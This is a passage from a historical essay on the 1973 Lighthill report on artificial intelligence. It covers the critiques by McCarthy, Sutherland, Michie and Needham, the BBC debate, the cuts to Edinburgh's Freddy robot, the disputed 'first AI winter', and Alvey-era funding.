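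The case is therefore stronger evidence against McCarthy's reading than against the categories. Lighthill's treatment of Winograd's thesis suggests that the boundary between B and C is more open to objection. Sutherland counted Winograd among the leading researchers in B. He also wrote that Lighthill had placed an Edinburgh group in C, although by Sutherland's definitions all the Edinburgh work was in A or B. The group was probably Longuet-Higgins's Theoretical Psychology Unit, and Longuet-Higgins was happy to be in C.

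These disagreements come from two different tests. Sutherland would admit a program to C only if it tried to reproduce the mistakes and limitations of real people or animals. Lighthill asked for comparison with experimental data, but in practice he credited C with a program that influenced psychologists, whether or not its author had tried to match human errors. Much of the most admired work in AI strengthens B under Sutherland's test but C under Lighthill's.

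Sutherland also objected to Lighthill's use of the word "robot", which he wanted to keep for machines with eyes and hands. Lighthill used it for everything in B, and Sutherland thought this had let the poor reputation of those machines spread to research on language and vision that had gone much better.

Michie proposed dividing the field twice instead of once, into theory and experiment and into technology and biology. In his scheme, robots belong on the experimental side, as wind tunnels do in the study of flight, and a theory of intelligence can serve both technology and biology. This avoids the oddity of treating a kind of equipment as the link between two sciences. But his funding proposal was close to Lighthill's separation. He wanted the SRC's Engineering Board to fund the work nearer to A and its Science Board to fund the work nearer to C, because computer scientists who knew no psychology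 and psychologists who knew no computer science were both making important contributions. Sutherland preferred a single panel for AI, linguistics and the psychology of thought. Michie later came to favour Lighthill's vocabulary, and in *Lighthill 17 years on* he called AI a "vital bridge" between computing and the biology of cognition.

### Whether the combinatorial explosion was news

Lighthill blamed the field's disappointments on a failure to recognise what the combinatorial explosion implied. McCarthy answered that AI researchers had recognised the problem from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it. One of Needham's examples of a heuristic was to travel from Cambridge to Edinburgh by going first to London. The rule isn't always right, but it spares the traveller from considering every road out of Cambridge. Sutherland added that AI would be a dull subject if computers could become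 intelligent through huge random searches.

The reply refutes the suggestion that researchers had overlooked something obvious, although McCarthy admitted that some had briefly expected too much from general heuristics for proving theorems. It does not explain where the heuristics come from. The theorem of Hart, Nilsson and Raphael has the same gap. It guarantees the right answer even if the estimate h is zero everywhere, but the program then has no guidance and explores in every direction. Only a good estimate makes the search short, and Lighthill complained that a human had to provide it.

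Sutherland thought this was beside the point, since finding out how to express human knowledge in a usable form was one of B's purposes. An example Michie gave in *Nature* supports this argument better than Sutherland did. A program that interprets a line drawing of flat-sided objects has to determine what each line represents, such as an edge that sticks out, an edge that goes in, a crack or the border of a shadow. At one type of corner where three lines meet, there are about 125,000 combinations of labels, but only about 70 can occur in a real scene. At one type with four lines, only 10 of about six million can occur. People worked out the geometry, as Lighthill would have pointed out. But they only had to do it once for all drawings of this kind, so the knowledge was much more general than the facts about one compound or one chess opening. It still didn't apply to objects without flat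 sides, such as a cat or a crumpled coat.

Sutherland conceded that nobody could yet see how to make a program create its own heuristics. McCarthy thought programs could not make much progress in acquiring knowledge until researchers discovered how to represent knowledge of the world in a program. Sutherland called Lighthill's doubts that heuristics could cope with very large stores of knowledge "almost an act of faith" because nobody could yet know. He was right, but he had no better grounds for his own confidence that progress was accelerating.

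### What Lighthill's supporters wanted

Needham accepted the spirit of the classification and compared it to Caesar's division of Gaul into three parts, which was no doubt also contentious in detail. He called "Artificial Intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a very mixed bunch of activities. He considered whether there was any middle ground between studying intelligent creatures and making machines do complicated and useful things, and suggested that one could always make machines do complicated and useless things.

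Needham's conclusion was less hostile to AI than his jokes, and it didn't support a general cut in funding. He thought it would be disastrous for the SRC to decide that AI was bad and deserved no support, because this would penalise sound attempts to program computers to do new and difficult things. He thought it would be equally disastrous to give AI privileged access to money. He wanted no policy on AI, because the name didn't refer to anything definite enough to have a policy about.

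Longuet-Higgins praised Lighthill for asking whether each project's purpose was technological or scientific. He wanted to know exactly what a technological project would achieve, what it would cost and how likely it was to succeed, and which science a scientific project would benefit. He thought AI would benefit the sciences of human thought and perception, which he grouped as mathematical, linguistic, psychological and physiological. He suggested calling them "cognitive science", in the singular, because nobody could ultimately study any of them in isolation.

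Longuet-Higgins disagreed with Lighthill on one point, the relative importance of the brain's hardware and its software. An engineer can open up a computer to understand its circuits, but the circuits alone won't explain what its programs do. Longuet-Higgins thought that psychology had to answer the corresponding questions about people, and that anyone proposing a theory could state it in enough detail only as a computer program. Anyone who ran the program would then see at once if the theory was defective.

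He also had some sympathy for Sutherland's version of B. He thought that proving a theorem, planning a strategy in master chess, following a conversation at a cocktail party and reading an aunt's handwriting all needed the same ability to combine a wide range of knowledge very quickly, and he saw a place for research on such shared problems. So one of Lighthill's most prominent supporters believed in a general subject, though he valued it mainly for what it could reveal about the human mind and was not particularly enthusiastic about the idea of a bridge.

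### McCarthy's complaints about his own field

McCarthy ended his review by asking whether AI had deserved the attack. He thought much of the field had what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. Someone would get a computer to do something new and announce it in a paper, often without coherently explaining how the program worked. His example was a newsletter that printed the scores of computer chess games as if the players were humans whose thinking could not be inspected. He wanted to know why a program had missed the right move, what kind of position had caused the mistake, and how a later program might recognise such positions.

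McCarthy wrote that other researchers worked only on theories they could already express mathematically, even when those theories had little to do with intelligence. Still others invented general schemes meant to handle any problem once someone added the relevant knowledge, and some published predictions that failed along with the schemes. He expected one such scheme to succeed eventually but wished that the inventors would be more guarded. He also noted that nobody had written a comprehensive review of AI, probably because the field was confused about its main approaches and achievements. Overall, he rated AI's progress as perhaps faster than that of most social sciences and slower than that of many physical sciences.

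McCarthy's first complaint, that many experimenters were not even trying to learn about mechanisms, is more damaging to B than most of what Lighthill wrote. If B is a basic science of intelligent mechanisms, its experiments have to reveal something about them. Lighthill could have accepted this aim and argued that the researchers were pursuing it badly. Instead he denied them the aim, which was an easier argument for them to answer.

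### The debate at the Royal Institution

In 1973 Lighthill defended his position against Michie, Gregory and McCarthy on *Controversy*, a BBC television series in which a speaker presented a provocative thesis to a panel of opponents and an audience in the Royal Institution's lecture theatre in London. Cole (2017), a historian of the institution, gives the programme's title as "The General Purpose Robot is a Mirage". The title favoured Lighthill because it focused the debate on the failure of general-purpose machines, his strongest argument, rather than on his weaker claim that B had no purpose except to help A and C.

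McCarthy (1973) wrote in *Outline of Debate Presentation* that he thought he could refute Lighthill by showing that there were real questions about intellectual mechanisms and that experiments could help to answer them. His list of topics included searching through possibilities, representing information, induction and learning. A Soviet computer scientist had called chess the fruit fly of AI, and McCarthy meant to ask whether Lighthill would recommend doing genetics on elephants. He planned to answer Lighthill's speculation about why men build robots by suggesting that it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist assess AI. He also intended to admit that the public could legitimately complain that the experiments had not contributed enough to a theory.

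Sources disagree about the date of the debate. AIAI's *BBC TV*, the University of Edinburgh's page for the recording, gives June 1973, while Wikipedia's article on the report gives 9 May. The computer file containing McCarthy's outline is dated 22 June 1973, which fits a recording late that month better than one in May. The BBC edited the recording before broadcasting it, so some sources may have confused the recording with the broadcast. McCarthy later placed the debate in 1974, but he had discussed the edited version in a letter to its producer, Dominic Flessati, at the start of January that year.

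In that letter McCarthy (1974) called the editing fair and the result representative, and thought the cuts had mostly improved it. His one minor complaint was that the BBC had cut Lighthill's remark that hydrodynamics, his own subject, was also to some extent played out. McCarthy thought scientists who knew more about physics than about AI could have used the remark to judge how pessimistic Lighthill was in general.

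McCarthy (1990) told a more dramatic version. He recalled pointing out that scientists had studied turbulence, the irregular motion of fluids, for 100 years without fully understanding it, and being "completely floored" when Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. The letter is the safer guide to the tone, since McCarthy wrote it within months of the debate. In both versions Lighthill was consistent, because he was willing to be as impatient with his own field as with AI. But McCarthy wrote that other hydrodynamicists had not given up on turbulence and had since made considerable advances.

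## British funding after the report and later appeals to it

Flowers received Lighthill's survey in March 1972, and Michie recalled that it then circulated informally among government departments and agencies. Freddy, the Edinburgh robot, lost its funding in February 1973. This was the best-known cut in British AI, and publication can't explain it, because the SRC didn't publish the survey until two months later. The unpublished text may well have been responsible, but the timing doesn't prove it, because the SRC also knew about the quarrels at Edinburgh.

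### Freddy and the new department at Edinburgh

The last version of Freddy had binocular vision and a mechanical arm that hung from a gantry. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Code, Cognition and Edinburgh*, it could identify the parts of a wooden model in a random pile and assemble them. Its designers followed Gregory's maxim that the world is the cheapest store of information about itself. A robot that can look again has less need to work out everything its last action left unchanged, which the blind robot in Michie's example could not do.

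Michie saw Freddy as an argument for the bridge because trained psychologists such as Harry Barrow had worked on it alongside engineers. This is good evidence that the two groups could cooperate, but weaker evidence that their cooperation had succeeded by Lighthill's standards, since assembling wooden models was neither a factory job nor a test of a theory about people.

Some work continued for a time after the loss of funding. The university dates Freddy II to 1973–1976, and the team's paper on its assembly system appeared in 1975.

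American researchers protested, but too late to save the project. Agar lists a letter to Flowers of 16 May 1973 from Nils Nilsson and ten others at SRI (a Californian research institute), Stanford, MIT and the University of Southern California, and another of 1 June from Charles Rosen, also of SRI. In December a correspondent named Rutovitz made a better argument than these protests, proposing a robot vehicle for Mars, which the Jet Propulsion Laboratory was then planning, as a practical example of category B work. The vehicle would have had a specific job, so research that made it possible would have contributed to category A, as Lighthill said the bridge should.

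Howe writes that the university's School of Artificial Intelligence had failed to reduce the tension between its senior staff, so the University Court appointed a committee under Norman Feather. In 1974 the committee recommended keeping AI research but replacing the school with a single Department of Artificial Intelligence. Bernard Meltzer, who worked on automated reasoning, became its first head. Michie received a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. The tension among staff explains this arrangement at least as well as Lighthill's categories do.

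In a letter of November 1982, which Agar quotes, Lighthill wrote that the changes after his report "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Williams (2024) describes the same period as lean and puts the Edinburgh department's academic staff at only four by 1979.

That figure exaggerates the decline, because some of the people who left were still working nearby. Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin moved to Edinburgh's computer science department in 1979, and Michie had his own unit. The small department also did important research. David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Alan Bundy showed that a program could control its search for a solution to a mathematical problem by reasoning about which methods to use, instead of trying one step after another. This directly addressed the combinatorial explosion. Lighthill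 was right that good work continued, but a department of four people is a poor example of flourishing.

### What the Science Research Council still supported

Lighthill thought that A and C had too little in common to share funding arrangements. Michie believed that officials accepted this idea and would support the "machine" wing or the "brain" wing of AI but nothing in between. The SRC's committees don't fully match his description. *The Early Days of the AISB* (Alonso, 2024) notes that the SRC set up a standing Artificial Intelligence Panel in 1974, which was closer to the single panel Sutherland had requested than to Lighthill's separation. The SRC evidently still regarded AI as a subject, although the panel's existence doesn't show how much category B research the SRC was willing to fund.

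Alonso, a former vice-chair of the British AI society AISB, calls Britain's AI winter "rather mild". Edinburgh and Sussex started AI courses in 1974–75, and Sussex began a programme in cognitive studies. In 1976 the SRC promoted a computer network linking Edinburgh, Manchester and two laboratories, and in 1977 one of its committees set up a group to advise on software for AI. The SRC continued to award grants to Edinburgh researchers, including Michie.

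In January 1973 the society had about £5 in hand, and its former chair Max Clowes feared for its future. But it held its first conference in Brighton in 1974, became independent of the British Computer Society and gained members steadily. Its July 1973 newsletter carried a parody, "The Darkvale Report on Applied Mathematics", from the "Serendipity Resources Council".

One item on Alonso's list, a 1972 SRC panel's recommendation to create at least one more major centre for machine intelligence, supports the opposite conclusion. It came before Lighthill's survey was published, so it can't show that support survived the survey. It is better evidence that British AI had been expecting to expand. An overview titled *Lighthill 1973 Report* records that research continued but that no major new effort began until a meeting in September 1982. Losing that expected growth may have hurt British AI more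 than losing Freddy.

Michie also described an exodus of trained researchers. He thought Lighthill had expected them to join established groups in automation or neuropsychology. Instead, he said, most found jobs overseas, and the most gifted were the most likely to leave because they were the easiest to employ. His account is credible about his own group, but he gave no figures, and it can't establish how many researchers the whole country lost.

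British AI was never spread evenly over dozens of universities, and Edinburgh and Sussex were its two main centres even before the report. The common account that the government ended support for AI at all but two or three universities therefore wrongly suggests that a large national programme collapsed. Edinburgh suffered the most famous cut but remained one of the main centres. The damage fell at least as much on particular projects and people within a university as on universities that had to give up the subject. Some smaller groups elsewhere probably did fail to win grants.

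### Whether there was a first AI winter

Many accounts date the first AI winter to 1974–1980 and name Lighthill as a cause. The historian Thomas Haigh rejected this in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2023). He pointed to the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an American-based society for computing professionals. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, or one in every eleven ACM members. Total ACM membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978.

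Haigh also used Google's Ngram data, which track how often a phrase occurs in a large collection of books. "Artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s. This is much weaker evidence, since books attacking AI use the phrase as often as books praising it. Conference attendance is a better sign, and nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference in 1977.

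These measures show that interest in AI was growing, but they don't measure funding. A society can gain members while laboratories lose their grants. The figures are good evidence against the view that researchers abandoned AI in the 1970s, but they do little to answer Michie's complaint about lost funding in Britain.

Funding did become harder to get at some American laboratories, for reasons that had little to do with Lighthill. In the 1960s American AI relied heavily on the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, whose AI budget was reportedly larger than everyone else's combined. MIT and Stanford received most of the money, without competitive review or having to promise specific results. Haigh explains that Congress, worried during the Vietnam era about military power over universities, passed legislation in 1973 to prevent ARPA from funding work not directly related to military needs. The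 agency then became DARPA, with a D for Defense, and attached more conditions to its money, which would have hurt basic AI research even without Lighthill's report.

Haigh suggests that the AI winter is prominent in the field's memory because the laboratories most affected also produced the people who gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. According to TWiT's summary of a later interview, he called it a funding "frost" at elite laboratories. Howe thinks Lighthill's report also reduced confidence in the United States, though less than in Britain. That is possible, but American policy had a separate cause that was enough to explain it.

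Haigh writes that the SRC commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory, but his main source, Agar, found only that the SRC gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. If Haigh is right, the SRC needed a justification for the cut more than it needed Lighthill's particular arguments, and another critical reviewer might have provided one just as well.

It is still reasonable to think that the report hurt AI in Britain. Howe, who ran a department through most of the period, remembers a massive loss of confidence among senior academics that lasted about ten years. His testimony fits the lack of expansion and the small staff, but the panels, courses and grants that Alonso lists make a complete collapse hard to believe. Ambitious research in Britain did contract, and the report probably made the contraction worse. There is little evidence for the wider claim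 that Lighthill brought on an international winter.

### Alvey and Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems

Japan's Fifth Generation project did more than any British argument to restore public funding for AI in Britain. The Japanese government launched the project in the early 1980s to build a new type of computer for AI. Warren's Edinburgh Prolog came out of the years when British funding was scarce, and according to Howe it strongly influenced the project.

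In October 1982, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer wrote a pamphlet supporting a new British effort. By Alonso's account, they argued that Lighthill had been right in 1973 but would have been wrong in 1982. They were not neutral about the 1973 report, since Lighthill had named both of them among the people who helped him. They also recommended that Edinburgh receive a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities".

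Needham's change of side, which Alonso finds perplexing, was smaller than it looks. In 1973 he had opposed both a general cut and special treatment, with equal firmness. By 1982 he had a more definite kind of program to support, in expert systems, and his real change was to accept a special policy.

The government launched the Alvey programme in 1983 to fund joint projects in information technology between British companies and universities. Its label for AI was Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems (IKBS), meaning programs that combine automatic reasoning with a large store of human knowledge. Michie thought officials had invented the name so they could pay for AI without admitting it. Planning programs could pass as operations research, and logic programming could be justified as computer science. Machine learning was harder to disguise, and he believed it received less support as a result.

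The label also has an innocent explanation, because it describes the programs that companies wanted quite accurately. Martin Lam, a former civil servant, observed in a 1990 reassessment of the report in the *Knowledge Engineering Review* that IKBS fits Lighthill's category A very well. Officials who simply wanted useful products would have chosen much the same programme as officials who had accepted the A-B-C scheme.

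Alvey was broader in practice than its label suggests. At Edinburgh the department's academic staff rose from 4 to 15. Howe's list of its projects includes machine vision, unmanned vehicles and automated assembly. Edinburgh was therefore building assembly robots again within about ten years of Freddy's cancellation. The new projects had industrial partners, and Lighthill could reasonably have put them in category A.

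Lam doubted that the money was producing enough. He noted that the official reviewer of the IKBS work had counted an extra 150 to 200 professional staff in academic AI as a gain. Lam regarded the added staff as a means, not an end product. The reviewer's defence was that Alvey was a scientific programme, as international trade rules required. This defence is fair, and it also shows that a demand for practical results was hard to reconcile with public funding of this kind.

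### Lighthill in 1986 and the exchange of 1990

In 1986 *Machine Intelligence News* published an interview with Lighthill under the headline "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast". The expert systems boom bore out what he had said about specialisation, but the British government was again funding AI as a field, under another name.

Lighthill also described his purpose in stronger terms than he had used in the survey. In the passage Michie quotes, he said he had wanted to damp down enthusiasm for "cooperation between biologists and computer scientists" so that each side could develop as it needed to. The survey had argued that the bridge was failing, but a policy of discouraging attempts to build it needs the further argument that those attempts were doing harm. Lam, who worked from the published text, still credited Lighthill with seeing that computing and the study of the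 nervous system could benefit from each other.

In 1990, Lam judged that Lighthill had been right more often than wrong. He thought machine translation had turned out better than Lighthill expected, although one system had translated "satellite channel" into French as "Manche de satellite", as if it were the English Channel. He thought Lighthill's main mistake was to deny that the parts of AI had enough in common to deserve research as a whole.

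Lam's best contribution was to explain how the report became so powerful. He had served on a government research board and on a jury during the same period. In both, well-meaning people who did not know what to think were grateful when someone expressed a firm opinion, and they built their collective view around it. He believed that Lighthill's report had this effect on the scientific establishment, above all on the great majority who had not read it, for whom its reputation for being against AI was enough. This helps to explain why a document that praised some AI research could damage the whole subject.

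McCarthy (1990), in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, complained that Lam had accepted Lighthill's "eccentric partition" of the field. Peter Jackson, an AI researcher at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas, showed in *Reply to Lam* why the partition mattered. If expert systems belong to category A, he wrote, nobody can use their success to defend category B. Yet the if-then rules in expert systems had very mixed origins, going back to the mathematics of Emil Post. The old dispute over who deserved credit for list processing had resumed over expert systems, which were more profitable.

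Lam also considered whether the forecast had fulfilled itself, with category B declining because Lighthill had cut off its funding. He thought not, because AI research was under way worldwide and one British report could not have stopped it. Michie accepted that cutting funding in Britain might not have held the field back in America or Japan. But he replied that this was no comfort to British researchers, and that Lighthill's advice was supposed to benefit British science. Both were right, since the forecast can be a fair test of Lighthill's judgement about AI and still have done damage in the one country that acted on it.

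Michie tried to show the harm done by separating A from C. Many companies had built expert systems by interviewing specialists about how they made decisions. Psychologists could have warned them that skilled people often can't explain what they do. A good typist, for example, can type the alphabet in seconds but needs minutes to label a blank diagram of the keyboard. Michie proposed instead to give a program records of an expert's decisions and let it infer the rules. The company Brainware had installed a system of more than 30,000 rules for Siemens, and Michie said nobody could feasibly have built it from interviews.

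The example supports cooperation between psychologists and engineers, but it is a poor reason to blame Lighthill, because engineers who had never heard of the A-B-C scheme made the same mistake. Michie pointed out that government agencies in Japan and other countries had also backed the interview method.

### The report and the AI bubble

In December 2025 Bushell connected the report with the debate over whether AI is a true technological leap or a financial bubble, and remarked that the concern was not new. He was referring to the report's complaint that researchers had failed to keep their promises. That complaint holds up well as a warning against believing predictions.

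The Lighthill report is not a precedent for a bubble. A bubble forms when investors pay more for something than its future earnings can justify, and it can form around a technology that works. Lighthill reviewed university research that depended on public grants and had few investors, and he doubted that much of it worked.

The 1980s offer a much closer comparison. In his next column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes how governments inflated a bubble around expert systems, and how its collapse began the real AI winter, a two-decade slump. Lam saw the start of this slump, and his rejoinder in *Comments on Martin Lam's article* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 1990 about slow growth and big cutbacks in the American AI industry. The programs that disappointed investors were specialised, practical and full of human knowledge. Lighthill had recommended these qualities,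 so his classification would not have warned an investor in 1985.

Bushell also discusses the SRC's choice of an outsider, which the SRC defended as a way to get an unbiased view. A reviewer with no career in AI has less to gain from praising it. But Bushell accepts Agar's evidence that the SRC steered Lighthill, so the episode is a poor model of independence. Lam defended the choice by calling Lighthill an "inside-outsider" because of his varied background. Michie preferred the American review of machine translation in 1966, whose chairman was research director at Bell Laboratories and knew the technology well. That review was just as damning, and American funding for machine translation largely ended after it. Better-qualified reviewers might have given Michie an argument he could respect, but his robot might still have lost its funding.
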